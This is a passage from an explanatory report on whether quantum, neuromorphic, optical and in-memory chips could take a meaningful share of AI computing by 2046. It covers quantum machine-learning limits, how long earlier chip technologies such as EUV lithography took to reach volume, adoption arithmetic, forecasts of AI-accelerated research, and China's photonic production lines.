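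The other obstacle is depth, the number of layers in the network. Quantum gates can only do linear operations, but a neural network needs a non-linear step between layers. Squaring a list of numbers, for example, requires building the list into the circuit, so each layer has to repeat all the earlier layers several times. By the formula of Rattew and colleagues, with a million inputs and an error of 1%, every extra layer multiplies the number of steps by about 276. Language models have dozens of layers, and five would already take about 3 × 10¹³ steps, more than the 10¹² multiplications in the dense last layer that make up most of the ordinary calculation.

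Rattew and colleagues suspect that this growth is unavoidable in general, and suggest that quantum computers suit wide, shallow networks. They mention that other techniques might reach up to 25 layers, with some loss of accuracy. The first two speed-ups also need a passive QRAM. A later blueprint by Jain and colleagues makes a passive QRAM of a few hundred megabytes more plausible in principle.

### Quantum neural networks

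Researchers can train a quantum circuit directly instead of speeding up an existing network. The adjustable numbers are the settings of the circuit's gates, such as the angle by which a gate rotates a qubit. As in conventional training, an ordinary computer compares the measured output with the right answer and adjusts the settings. Small, noisy machines can already run such circuits.

Training often fails because the slopes used to decide which way to adjust the angles become extremely small, a problem known as a barren plateau. In a typical deep circuit, the average squared slope roughly halves with every added qubit. The number of runs needed to detect a slope is inversely proportional to its square. With 50 qubits, the computer would need about 10¹⁵ runs to determine which way to adjust a single angle, which would take about 3,000 years at 10,000 runs a second.

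Some circuits avoid the plateau, including quantum versions of the convolutional networks used for images. But Tomašev and colleagues report that ordinary computers can efficiently simulate these circuits, given some measurements of the data. The structure that keeps the slopes large also seems to keep the circuit simple enough to simulate. This pattern appears across many designs, but no theorem covers all of them. Gundlach and colleagues report that benchmarks have found little or no advantage for many quantum neural networks.

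In 2025 a team led by Hsin-Yuan Huang, with Google researchers, found a class of generative models that a quantum computer can train and sample from efficiently, while ordinary computers are believed to be unable to sample from them. Nobody has matched these models to a practical dataset yet.

Tomašev and colleagues also give a reason for optimism. An error-corrected quantum computer can run any ordinary neural network exactly, so engineers could start from a working network, add quantum operations and keep only those that improve it. The result would be at least as good as the original, but it would run much more slowly on a quantum computer, so the added operations would have to improve the network enough to justify an enormous slowdown.

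### Saving memory instead of time

An important new algorithm, described in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026), targets a different resource. The quantum computer reads data samples one at a time, uses each to adjust its state slightly, then discards it. Together, these adjustments act like access to the whole dataset in superposition, without QRAM. The algorithm then summarises quantum states with random measurements to produce a compact model that ordinary computers can use.

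Zhao and colleagues proved that a quantum computer can match ordinary machines that need nearly *D* units of memory for certain kinds of classification and data compression, where *D* is the number of features in each item. The size of the quantum computer grows only with a power of log *D*. The proof doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about which problems are hard, so faster chips or better software can't overturn it.

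They tested the idea in simulations on film reviews and on gene activity in blood cells. Fewer than 60 logical qubits matched the accuracy of methods that needed 10,000 to a million times as many memory units. This comparison counts one logical qubit as one stored number, so the other methods stored at most 60 million numbers. At four bytes each, those fill about 240 megabytes, which a cheap phone can hold. The saving would matter only for data with so many features that a model of them doesn't fit in ordinary memory.

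The algorithm also saves no time, since it must still read every sample. At 10,000 logical steps a second, a pass through 10¹³ tokens would take over 30 years. Tomašev and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the algorithm, accept that slow data loading may remain a barrier.

### Chemistry data and chip materials

Tomašev and colleagues expect the first practical benefit of quantum computers to AI to be training data. Simulating electrons suits a quantum computer because the input is small and the answer is often a single number, such as the energy of a molecule.

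The computation needed for accurate conventional methods grows with at least the sixth power of a molecule's size, so doubling the size takes at least 64 times the work. Density functional theory needs less computation, and doubling the size takes 8 to 16 times the work, but it relies on approximations that fail for some materials. AI models already learn from such calculations and then predict the properties of new molecules in a fraction of the time, but any errors in the training data carry over into the predictions.

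A quantum computer could calculate some of the difficult cases accurately, and an AI model could then learn from the results on ordinary GPUs. This division of labour has theoretical support, because researchers have proved that even simple conventional models, given some data from a quantum system, can solve certain prediction problems that are believed to be very hard without it. The benefit is limited because quantum computers can provably simulate how a system changes over time efficiently, but there is no such guarantee for finding its lowest-energy state, which is often what chemists want most.

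The same calculations could help with the materials in chips. Ferroelectric and phase-change memories depend on the arrangement of electrons and atoms in thin films, which chemists struggle to predict for some compounds. Tomašev and colleagues give an example from quantum hardware, where physicists still debate the origin of tiny defects that disturb superconducting qubits. A better simulation might explain the defects and suggest a manufacturing process that avoids them.

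Neither route needs quantum computers to run any of the AI workload. A useful chemistry calculation might need about 100 good logical qubits, which Quantinuum hopes to approach with a machine planned for 2029. Quantum computers doing such calculations would compete with conventional simulation rather than with GPUs multiplying matrices. A material found this way would still need the usual years of laboratory and factory tests, and if it improved ordinary chips, every other kind of hardware would have to perform better to compete with them.

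## How long a new kind of chip takes to reach volume

A new kind of chip can change who supplies AI computing by 2046 only if factories are making it in quantity well before then. Earlier technologies took from two to more than thirty years to get from the first serious work to commercial use. They took longer when they required changes to nearly all of the existing industry than when they left most of it as it was.

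### From a working device to a product

Developers of a new kind of chip have to produce a repeatable device, a test chip, a manufacturing process, packaging and software, and then find a first large customer and a second supplier. These stages overlap. Press releases usually come during the earliest stages, when a handful of devices work well, but a chip needs millions of devices that work alike.

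The ferroelectric diode that Katti and colleagues recommend for in-memory computing is at that early stage. They report that it reads and writes in under 10 nanoseconds, keeps its state for more than ten years and survives over a billion rewrites, and that it outperforms today's main memory types on everything except the number of rewrites it survives. The largest array they describe has only 16,384 cells. If one cell in a million were faulty, an array of that size would have no faults 98% of the time, but a 100-megabyte array with one bit per cell would contain about 800 bad cells, so its designers would need spare cells and a way to find the faults.

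A test chip combines the new devices with converters and control circuits, so it gives the first realistic energy figures. Its wafer spends roughly two to four months in a modern factory, so a team that waits for each result before designing the next chip gets at most three to six attempts a year.

A foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, must then make the device at consistent quality on thousands of wafers. TSMC, STMicroelectronics, Intel and GlobalFoundries already offer new kinds of memory that keep data without power. Most of these store one bit per cell, but Katti and colleagues want several. They consider digital neuromorphic chips the closest to market, because these use conventional memory blocks. They consider crossbars of new memory devices the furthest from it.

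The foundry must also show that the chips will last. Nobody can wait ten years to find out, so engineers run samples hot, which speeds up many kinds of ageing by a factor of

$$A = \exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{use}}} - \frac{1}{T_{\text{test}}}\right)\right]$$

Here *E<sub>a</sub>* is the energy barrier of the ageing process, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and the temperatures are in kelvin. With a barrier of 0.7 electronvolts, a common assumption for silicon, a chip ages about 78 times as fast at 125°C as at 55°C. A test of 1,000 hours, or six weeks, therefore covers about nine years of use. For a new material, engineers first have to measure the barrier by ageing samples at several temperatures, and the coolest samples take the longest.

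New kinds of chip face commercial problems as well as technical ones. A production line needs large, steady orders. A start-up can rarely place these by itself, so it depends on one big customer willing to take a risk. But big customers prefer a product that two firms can make, in case one has a fire, a run of faulty wafers or a change of owner.

### How long earlier technologies took

EUV lithography, the printing method behind all of today's leading AI chips, is the best-documented case of slow development. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) dates it to American experiments in 1981 related to microscopes and telescopes. The leading candidate for future chipmaking at the time was X-ray proximity lithography. IBM and the Japanese telephone company NTT both worked on it but later gave up because they couldn't solve the problems with its masks.

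In 1986 NTT's Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first images made with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to an audience that seemed not to believe them. Reviewers of an American proposal from the same year objected that silicon chips would never need features as small as 0.1 micrometres, a size chipmakers passed in the early 2000s. Specialists dismissed EUV, which eventually worked, and backed another method that failed, so confident verdicts on today's laboratory devices, favourable or not, deserve caution.

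According to *Making EUV* (Hofman, 2022), ASML's own history, the company started its EUV programme in 1997 and shipped prototypes in 2006. A research college in Albany, New York, used one to make the first full-size test chips in 2008. Samsung received a pre-production machine in 2010, the first production machine followed in 2013, and phones with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019. Jos Benschop, who had led the programme from the start, once predicted that volume production would begin in 2006, and has since admitted that he was 13 years out.

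The light source caused the delay. Engineers had expected the mirrors to be the hardest problem, but the German firm ZEISS solved it fairly quickly. The light source, which proved much harder, fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second, hitting each one twice. Early tests went so well that the team wondered whether the job would be easy, but it then struggled to reach 250 watts, the power needed to print 125 wafers an hour. Below that speed, the machines cost too much per chip. After the launch, chipmakers needed another one or two generations of manufacturing process to learn how to use them.

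Long-term investment kept the work going. Intel's chief executive approved $200 million for EUV research in 1992, according to VerWey, and ASML's *EUV lithography systems* puts the company's own spending at more than €6 billion over 17 years. In 2012 Intel, Samsung and TSMC agreed to pay part of the cost and took stakes in ASML. Output still grew slowly. ASML shipped its hundredth EUV machine ten years after the first pre-production one. In 2022 it was trying to increase output from 40 machines a year to about 60, and the main obstacle was its suppliers' capacity.

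High-bandwidth memory took about seven years to go from the start of development to a product on sale. AMD began work on it around 2008, SK Hynix made the first chips in 2013, and AMD sold the first graphics card that used them in 2015. The storage cells were ordinary, but stacking the memory chips, connecting them with vertical wires and placing the stack beside the processor were new. An industry body published a common standard in 2013, which let Samsung and later Micron make compatible parts and gave buyers a second supplier early.

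Google began work on its first TPU in 2013 and was using the chip in its data centres about two years later, in 2015. Designing, building and installing it took some 15 months. The chip used digital arithmetic and a well-established manufacturing process. Google was its own first customer and wrote its own software, so it didn't have to persuade anyone else to switch.

Some technologies that looked just as promising never reached volume production. HP's researchers announced a working memristor in 2008, and in 2010 HP and Hynix planned to bring memristor memory to market in 2013. HP then made memristor memory the centre of a new kind of computer, The Machine, which it announced in 2014. The prototype it showed in 2017 used ordinary memory chips.

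AT&T's Bell Laboratories demonstrated a digital optical processor in 1990, and the Israeli company Lenslet announced a commercial one in 2003. Neither led to a mass market, and ordinary chips kept improving. IBM's 2014 spiking chip, TrueNorth, had a million artificial neurons and drew only 65 milliwatts. Katti and colleagues list it as end-of-life.

| Technology | Start | First commercial or large-scale use | Years | What had to change |
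|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | 1986, first images presented | 2019 | 33 | light source, optics, masks, chemicals, factory practice |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 2008, development | 2015 | 7 | stacking and packaging |
| Google's TPU | 2013, project | 2015 | 2 | chip design, software |
| HP's memristor memory | 2008, device | planned for 2013, never sold | – | memory cell, manufacturing, computer design |
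| Bell Labs' optical processor | 1990, demonstration | none | – | nearly every component |
| IBM's TrueNorth | 2014, chip | none | – | chip design, software, type of network |

The table is only a rough guide because its starting points differ, but it suggests that digital neuromorphic chips such as NorthPole could follow the TPU's path and reach volume within a few years of a large company deciding to build them. Nothing in their manufacture prevents this, though a chip that a factory can make may still find no customers, as TrueNorth showed. Optical links resemble high-bandwidth memory in that the chips are familiar but the packaging is difficult. Memristor crossbars and optical processors need new devices, a new manufacturing process and new software all at once, as EUV and HP's memristors did.

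### Software, and the rival on sale in the launch year

Moving an AI model to a new chip means replacing several layers of software. Programmers write models in a framework, usually PyTorch, which passes each operation to a library of small programs tuned for one kind of chip. Nvidia has been building such libraries on CUDA, its programming platform, since 2007. PyTorch has more than 2,000 operations, but its developers can express them with about 250 simpler ones. The maker of a new chip has to supply fast versions of these, a compiler to combine them, and tools for finding errors.

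A customer that runs a few models at very large scale can do without most of this, because it needs only the operations those models use, and its savings on electricity and hardware can pay for a team to write them. Small customers run many different programs and can't justify the effort. New chips therefore tend to start with companies like Google and Amazon, which also control much of the world's AI compute.

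Existing models create a less visible kind of lock-in. Researchers test ideas on GPUs and keep the ones that run well there, so popular models consist largely of dense tables of weights. Researchers test spiking networks much less at large scale, and it is hard to know how much of their weaker accuracy comes from this lack of testing. A company that sells spiking chips has to offer a good model too.

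Coding agents, AI systems that write and test software by themselves, may weaken the first kind of lock-in. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, such agents working unaided in late 2026 completed 79% of the company's research tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models efficiently. Writing such code is close to what a new chip requires. Agents should improve at it quickly, because a program can check automatically whether the new chip gives the same results as a GPU. However, a new chip has fewer published examples for them to learn from.

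While a new kind of chip is in development, digital accelerators keep getting 30% to 40% more efficient each year. Designers settle a chip's main features two or three years before customers receive it, so the competing accelerators at launch can be 2.2 to 2.7 times as efficient as those available when the design was settled. After a delay as long as EUV's 13 years, they would be 30 to 79 times as efficient, if the gains continued that long. EUV succeeded despite its delay because chipmakers had no comparably cheap way to print finer patterns, whereas buyers waiting for a late AI chip can install the latest GPUs instead.

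### What developers and researchers forecast

Forecasts for the new hardware come mostly from people who build it, sell it or pay for it, and what they forecast can change while the date stays the same. For example, Semafor's *US Energy Department boosts quantum investments* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Darío Gil, an undersecretary at the US Department of Energy, set industry the goal of building a working quantum computer by 2028. By June 2026 the department was asking companies about machines with 150 to 250 logical qubits, according to Washington Technology's *Energy unveils plan to create scientifically-relevant quantum computer* (2026).

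The U.S. Department of Energy's official announcement, *Energy Department Announces Initiative* (2026), referred to logical qubits "numbering in the low hundreds". When the department opened its $215 million competition in September, it set the minimum at 100. FedScoop's *Energy competition aims to ‘maximize’ US chances in quantum race* describes a main prize pool of $100 million for teams that reach that number, with bonuses at 150 and 200.

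The quantum computers should be able to perform hundreds of millions of error-corrected operations, which could be very useful in chemistry. For neural networks, that is roughly enough for a single multiplication of two matrices of the size found in large language models, which a GPU does for a tiny fraction of a cent.

IBM said in 2025 that it would deliver a machine with 200 logical qubits in 2029. Quantinuum is aiming for about 100 in the same year, and the French company Alice & Bob for about 100 by 2030. IBM has met some earlier targets, such as delivering a chip with 1,121 physical qubits in 2023, as it had announced in 2020. A target for physical qubits is easier to meet than one for logical qubits because it doesn't specify an error rate.

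| Forecast | Made in | Expected date | Who made it, and their interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large volumes of switches with co-packaged optics | July 2026 | 2027–2028 | TrendForce, market researcher |
| Fault-tolerant quantum computer, at least 100 logical qubits | 2025–2026 | 2028 | U.S. Department of Energy, funds the work |
| Quantum computer with 200 logical qubits | 2025 | 2029 | IBM, would sell it |
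| Neuromorphic and analog chips 10 to 100 times more efficient than 2020 chips | April 2026 | 2036–2046 | Katti and colleagues, develop memory devices for such chips |
| Quantum computers with large energy savings | April 2026 | after 2050 | Katti and colleagues, work on a competing technology |
| Little effect of quantum computers on deep learning without a breakthrough | November 2025 | to about 2035–2045 | Gundlach and colleagues, university researchers |

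The optimistic and pessimistic quantum forecasts are compatible. The Department of Energy wants a first machine for scientists, while Katti and colleagues ask when quantum computers will save energy on a large scale. Katti and colleagues expect quantum computers to cut energy use by a factor of 10,000 to a million, but only for narrow classes of problems and after major advances in error correction. Gundlach and colleagues base their conclusion on an estimated ten-trillionfold handicap.

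The neuromorphic forecast matters most for 2046, and its range is wide enough to decide the outcome. A large gain in 2036 would leave ten years for sales to grow, while one in 2046 would leave none. Katti and colleagues present their estimates as approximate and base them on their own judgement as well as published figures.

### From first sales to a tenth of the market

Suppose a new technology supplies a share *s*₀ of newly installed AI compute in some year, and its share doubles every *d* years. The time it needs to reach a target share *s* is

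$$t = d \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{s}{s_0}\right)$$

Growing from 0.1% to 10% is a hundredfold increase, which takes 6.6 doublings. A technology with a 0.1% share in 2032 would therefore reach 10% in late 2038 or 2039 if its share doubled every year, and in 2045 if it doubled every two years.

| Year with 0.1% of new compute | Share doubles every year | Every 18 months | Every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
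| 2028 | 2035 | 2038 | 2041 |
| 2032 | 2039 | 2042 | 2045 |
| 2036 | 2043 | 2046 | 2049 |
| 2040 | 2047 | 2050 | 2053 |

The TPU gives some idea of which column is realistic. Google first installed it in 2015, and it made up 21.6% of the compute that the five largest designers shipped at the end of 2025. Its share doubled every 1.3 years on average if it started at 0.1% of the market, or every 2.3 years if it started at 1%. Google had a guaranteed customer, ample money and a conventional chip, so matching the TPU's growth would be a good result for an outsider with an unfamiliar technology.

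Even 0.1% of the AI compute sold in late 2026 comes to about 11,000 H100-equivalents a quarter, and no neuromorphic or optical processor sells to data centres at anything like that rate. The market has been growing 2.5-fold a year, so a supplier would have to raise output fivefold every year to double its share annually. Digital chipmakers can grow quickly by ordering more of what existing factories already produce. Suppliers of a new device would also need factories to install new equipment, and ASML's increase from 40 machines a year to 60 shows how slow that can be when thousands of firms supply the parts.

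By these calculations, a technology needs a 0.1% share of sales by about 2033 if that share then doubles every two years, or by 2039 if it doubles every year. That leaves little time for devices that still have only a few thousand cells.

### Whether AI can shorten the wait

Some forecasters think AI will soon do much of the world's research, which could make the time past chips took to reach volume a poor guide to the future. Their main evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of it was open to several interpretations.

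The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, took this to mean that AI now speeds up progress at the company 1.7-fold. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that under their most aggressive earlier model, the chance of such a speed-up by November 2026 was less than 4%. They all now expect AI to outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Most of their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

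Other measurements from the same month are more mixed. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the models kept improving exponentially at some tasks but were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful.

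OpenAI reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents could finish alone rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. That is rapid progress, though the agents still failed more than half the time. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show agents falling further behind the forecasts. Companies' data on everyday work are probably a better guide to what agents can do now, but they don't refute a forecast about 2027.

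Research on AI models takes place almost entirely on computers, whereas hardware research also has to wait for materials and machines. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI will keep improving quickly but expect human and organisational change to set the pace of its effects. They mention the argument that AI could speed up the discovery of drugs while clinical trials still take years. In their view the next step is to ask how the trials could become faster. The same reasoning applies to chips, where some stages have a good deal of slack and others hardly any:

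| Stage | What AI software can speed up | What still takes physical time |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable device | choosing materials, simulating devices | making and measuring samples |
| Test chip | designing and checking circuits | two to four months in the factory per attempt |
| Manufacturing process | planning experiments, finding causes of faults | adjusting machines over thousands of wafers, ageing tests |
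| Packaging | simulating heat and stress | assembling and testing real units |
| Software | nearly all of it | final tests on finished chips |
| First large customer | adapting the customer's models | trial installations, contracts, confidence |
| Second supplier | adapting the design to another factory | building and equipping that factory |

AI can also reduce the number of slow steps. If better simulation let a team reach a working chip in four attempts instead of ten, and each attempt took three months in the factory, the team would save a year and a half. Simulation helps least with new materials, because its accuracy depends on measurements that nobody has made yet. The designers of EUV's light source, for example, needed a full-size machine to discover what went wrong at full power.

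A hypothetical device needs ten more years to reach the market, four for design and software and six for factory work and physical tests. If AI made design and software ten times faster, the total would fall to 6.4 years, and the device would go on sale in 2033 instead of late 2036. If its share of new compute then started at 0.1% and doubled every 18 months, it would reach 10% in 2043 instead of late 2046. Making design and software instantaneous would save only about five more months.

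Robots that ran laboratories and factories around the clock could shorten the other six years, and a government or a very large company could pay for several approaches in parallel. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 and 2028 is about AI that does the work of researchers and office workers, so it doesn't by itself imply such robots. But if that AI arrives on their schedule, it would have almost twenty years before 2046 to help build the robots, and past durations would be a much weaker guide to the 2030s.

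Faster research would help the makers of ordinary chips too. Nvidia and Google have more engineers, more manufacturing data and more compute for AI agents than any start-up, and a digital chip needs fewer physical experiments than a new material. Rapid change in AI models would also put specialised hardware at a disadvantage. A chip designed around one type of network in 2029 might not reach customers until 2032. By then, AI researchers working twice as fast as before would have produced six years' worth of new designs. A GPU can run most of those with new software, while an optical mesh or a crossbar with fixed weights might suit none of them.

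## Where the new chips would be made, and from what materials

Nearly all of today's AI accelerators come from TSMC factories that use EUV machines. Neuromorphic, optical and quantum chips can come from older factories, which exist in many more countries. But computers built with these chips also need other parts, which can bring back the dependence on TSMC's EUV factories or create a new one.

### What each technology needs from a factory

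Digital neuromorphic chips are the easiest to make. IBM's NorthPole uses a 12-nanometre process and SpiNNaker2 a 22-nanometre one, and neither needs EUV or any unusual material. But Intel makes its Loihi 2 with a process that uses EUV.

Chips that keep their weights in on-chip memory (SRAM) also gain less from the newest processes than GPUs do. TSMC's published SRAM cell size is 0.074 square micrometres at 16 nanometres, 0.027 at 7 and 0.021 at 5, and it has hardly shrunk since. Such a chip could hold about 3.5 times as much memory in the same area if it moved from 16 to 5 nanometres, but going on to 3 nanometres would add almost nothing.

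In-memory chips can be made in an ordinary factory, but they need a new material. IBM's HERMES chip uses a 14-nanometre process and places the memory cells among the metal wires above the transistors, so most of the production line can stay as it is. Phase-change cells are made of germanium, antimony and tellurium, in films so thin that very little of each element is needed.

An optical processor usually combines an optical chip with an electronic one. Lightmatter reportedly uses a 90-nanometre process for the optics and a 12-nanometre one for the electronics, according to *Controlling Light*, Matthew Reynolds's analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, from around the start of 2024. The optical chip is made on a silicon-on-insulator (SOI) wafer, in which a layer of glass stops the light from leaking away. The French firm Soitec is the leading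 supplier of these wafers.

Optical chips are harder to package than ordinary chips. The core of an optical fibre is about 9 micrometres wide and the waveguide it feeds is about half a micrometre, so a machine has to align them very precisely, one fibre at a time. *硅光集成与光电融合* (周, 冉 and colleagues, 2025), a Chinese review of silicon photonics, lists packaging, heat and combining different materials on one chip among the unsolved problems.

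Optical links have the same ingredients. TSMC's COUPE process pairs 6-nanometre electronics with 65-nanometre optics.

Superconducting quantum chips don't need fine printing either. Their key part, the Josephson junction, is an insulating film one or two nanometres thick between two layers of superconducting metal. The junction is often more than 100 nanometres across, but it is hard to make the film equally thick in every junction. Quantinuum's machines hold charged atoms above a chip with even coarser patterns, but they need lasers and a vacuum chamber.

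| Technology | Typical process | EUV | Special materials or parts | Hardest step after the chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital accelerators | 3 to 5 nm | yes | high-bandwidth memory | joining processor and memory |
| Spiking and other digital neuromorphic chips | 12 to 22 nm; Loihi 2 finer | only Loihi 2 | none | connecting hundreds of chips |
| In-memory chips | 14 nm and older | no | germanium, antimony, tellurium | calibration |
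| Optical processors | optics 90 to 180 nm, electronics 12 to 28 nm | not for the optics | SOI wafers, indium phosphide lasers | attaching fibres, lasers and electronics |
| Optical links | optics 40 to 130 nm, electronics down to 6 nm | for the newest electronics | SOI wafers, indium phosphide lasers, germanium detectors | stacking chips, attaching fibres |
| Quantum processors | features of 100 nm or more | no | superconducting metals, or trapped atoms | refrigerators or vacuum chambers, lasers |

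### Optical chips and the EUV bottleneck

The claim that optical chips can do without EUV is correct for the optics. The narrowest line that a lithography machine can print is roughly

$$R = k\,\frac{\lambda}{NA}$$

where λ is the wavelength of the machine's light, *NA* measures how wide a cone of light its lens collects, and *k* depends on the factory's skill. With *k* = 0.3, a machine from the 1990s generation (248 nanometres, *NA* 0.8) prints lines about 93 nanometres wide. The best deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, the generation before EUV, reach 43, and EUV reaches 12. A waveguide has to be about as wide as the wavelength of the light it carries. Infrared light of 1,550 nanometres shortens to about 440 inside silicon, so even the oldest of these machines can print the waveguide.

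Good DUV machines and careful etching matter even for coarse patterns, because the lines must still be accurate. A microring made one nanometre too wide responds to a wavelength about one nanometre longer. Ten wavelengths that share 1 terahertz of spectrum are only 0.8 nanometres apart, so this error would shift the ring onto its neighbour's wavelength, and a heater would have to shift it back.

The electronics are a different matter. Yichen Shen, the founder of Lightelligence, said in 2020 that optical chips would let 28-nanometre electronics achieve the effect of 7-nanometre chips, in a speech that CSIS translates. Suppose a share *e* of an optical processor's energy goes to its converters, amplifiers and digital circuits, and older electronics use *k* times as much energy for the same work. The whole processor then uses

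$$e \times k + (1 - e)$$

times as much as the same design with the newest electronics. By Dally's account, smaller transistors made Nvidia's chips 2.5 to 3 times as efficient over twelve years, roughly the step from 28 nanometres to 4. If electronics take 80% of the energy, building them at 28 nanometres makes the processor use 2.2 to 2.6 times as much. That overstates the loss a little, because converters gain less from small transistors than digital logic does.

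So far, optics haven't saved enough to leave the builder ahead. Lightmatter's 2025 processor reached about a seventh of the H100's rated efficiency. The Chinese foundry SMIC reportedly made ACCEL, the Tsinghua vision chip, with a 180-nanometre process, but ACCEL has little need for good electronics because it has no ADC and stores very few weights. A processor for language models also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is as hard for China to get as advanced logic.

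CSIS makes a better case for combining chips from older factories with optical links. Lightelligence's Hummingbird uses light to connect electronic circuits that TSMC makes at 28 nanometres, and Reynolds argues that where moving data is the bottleneck, a system like this could outperform more advanced chips that lack optical links. Lightelligence published no figures to support its claims for Hummingbird. Optical links also don't reduce the energy used for arithmetic, which is why Huawei's linked machines draw so much more power than Nvidia's.

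A production line can avoid EUV and still depend on foreign machines. A photonic pilot line that opened in Wuxi in September 2024 had more than 100 top-tier international chipmaking machines, according to TrendForce. Prinano, a Chinese start-up, says it has avoided even DUV by pressing patterns into the wafer with a stamp, a method called nanoimprint. By its own figures, it makes 8-inch photonic wafers at a tenth of the usual cost (TechNews 科技新報, *中國新創稱擺脫 DUV 依賴！靠奈米壓印生產光子晶片「成本大砍 90%」*, 2026). Nanoimprint suits coarse, repetitive patterns, but a stamp that wears or picks up dust repeats its faults on every wafer.

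### China's attempt to "change lanes and overtake"

Chinese advocates of photonics say it would let China "change lanes and overtake", a phrase from driving. They argue that optical components don't need the EUV machines that export controls keep out of China, and that light can do the heavy multiplication while older electronics control it. China could then lead in photonics even if it can't catch up in electronic chips. *China positions itself to lead in future technologies like photonic chips*, from the German China-research institute MERICS, adds that the country already has plenty of the older machinery and is strong in optical fibre and lasers, which are made with techniques similar to those for photonic chips.

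The economist Chen Wenling, of a government-backed think tank, made the argument in March 2023. Chen expected a Chinese photonic production line to be complete that year, and said the chips would have more than 1,000 times the speed and capacity of silicon chips. CSIS identifies the line as a project of the Beijing company Sintone, whose president, Sui Jun, had stressed that the line needed no EUV machines.

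Sintone's line seems to have failed, or at least to have missed its date. CSIS had already called its status unclear. Jamestown Foundation's *Illuminating the Future* quotes Sui in 2024 but calls a different line, in Wuxi, China's first photonic pilot line. The Wuxi line belongs to CHIPX, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University institute. ICviews' *Photonic Chips* (2025), an interview with CHIPX's director, Jin Xianmin, also calls the Wuxi line the first.

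CHIPX works with thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal layer in which a voltage quickly changes the speed of light, so it suits fast modulators. MERICS still describes the Wuxi line as a research line, though its capacity of 12,000 six-inch wafers a year exceeds that of similar European lines. Jin says it has made "7nm-equivalent" photonic devices on DUV machines, but with a lower yield. Transistor generations are a poor measure of optical parts, so the label is little guide to how the devices would perform. Jin also expects light and electronics to work together rather than one replacing the other. The institute's main complaint is a lack of money. Turing Quantum, the company Jin runs, has raised 800 million yuan (about $110 million) in all, while the American firm PsiQuantum raised $1 billion in one round.

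China looks more likely to reach high-volume production on ordinary silicon lines. Maxscend, which makes radio chips for phones, told investors in August 2026 that its silicon photonics process was in the last stage of qualification, according to the Russian news report *Maxscend переходит от радиочастотных чипов к оптическим для ИИ-центров обработки данных* (2026). The process would share a line that handles about 9,000 SOI wafers a month. These 12-inch wafers have four times the area of CHIPX's, so the line processes about 36 times as much wafer area as CHIPX's does, though most of it now goes to radio chips.

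Other Chinese lines are smaller or newer. A platform in Wuhan offers silicon photonics on a 12-inch, 40-nanometre line, according to GMT8 Press' *The first domestic 12-inch silicon photon chip production line* (2025). A 1.2-billion-yuan, 90-nanometre line in Suzhou began construction in March 2026 and is planned to open by the end of the year (GMT8 Press' *The country's first 8-inch production line for silicon-based photonic chips* (2026)). Its chips are intended for 1.6- and 3.2-terabit optical modules, so they would carry data rather than do calculations.

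*西北首条8英寸硅光中试线通线 助力陕西撬动千亿光子产业* (何, 2025) reports that the builders of a silicon photonics pilot line in Xi'an imported a 130-nanometre process package from imec, the Belgian research centre. According to *8 英寸硅光核心工艺公开 国产光子芯片研发实现降本提速* (李, 2026), a Chinese start-up that sent a design abroad used to pay over 3 million yuan and wait up to 12 months. At the Xi'an line, the promised wait is two to three months, at less than a third of the cost. Over five design attempts, that would cut the total wait from up to five years to about one.

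China is also building capacity for the packaging that optical systems need. 星辰技术, a state-owned company in Wuhan, has started trial production on the country's first 3D packaging line, at a cost of more than 7 billion yuan. It plans to reach 20,000 wafers a month in early 2027, and its products include chips that combine optics and electronics, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸首條3D封裝產線動了 拚明年Q1月產2萬片晶圓* (2026).

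Optical computing is still at the laboratory stage. The Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems opened at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in June 2026 to study chip designs, components, algorithms and commercial uses. *China opens photonic computing lab to bypass US chip curbs* (Stan, 2026) describes it as a joint effort with Lightelligence. Its director, Zou Weiwen, calls optical computing an important route to more computing power, but warns that researchers must overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips reach their theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab to power AI*). Zou also says the field lacks mature software and algorithms to make full use of the hardware (All About Industries, *China accelerates the chip race with new advancements in photonics*).

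Shen is far more confident. In July 2026, three months after Lightelligence listed its shares in Hong Kong, Shen told the China Securities Journal that 30% or even 50% of the chips in computing centres would be optical within three to five years. The forecast was for a share of chips, and Shen was discussing links inside racks, where Shen estimated that over 95% of the data still travels as electricity. A data centre could therefore meet the forecast by using many small optical transceivers while GPUs did all the computing.

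### Factories in other countries

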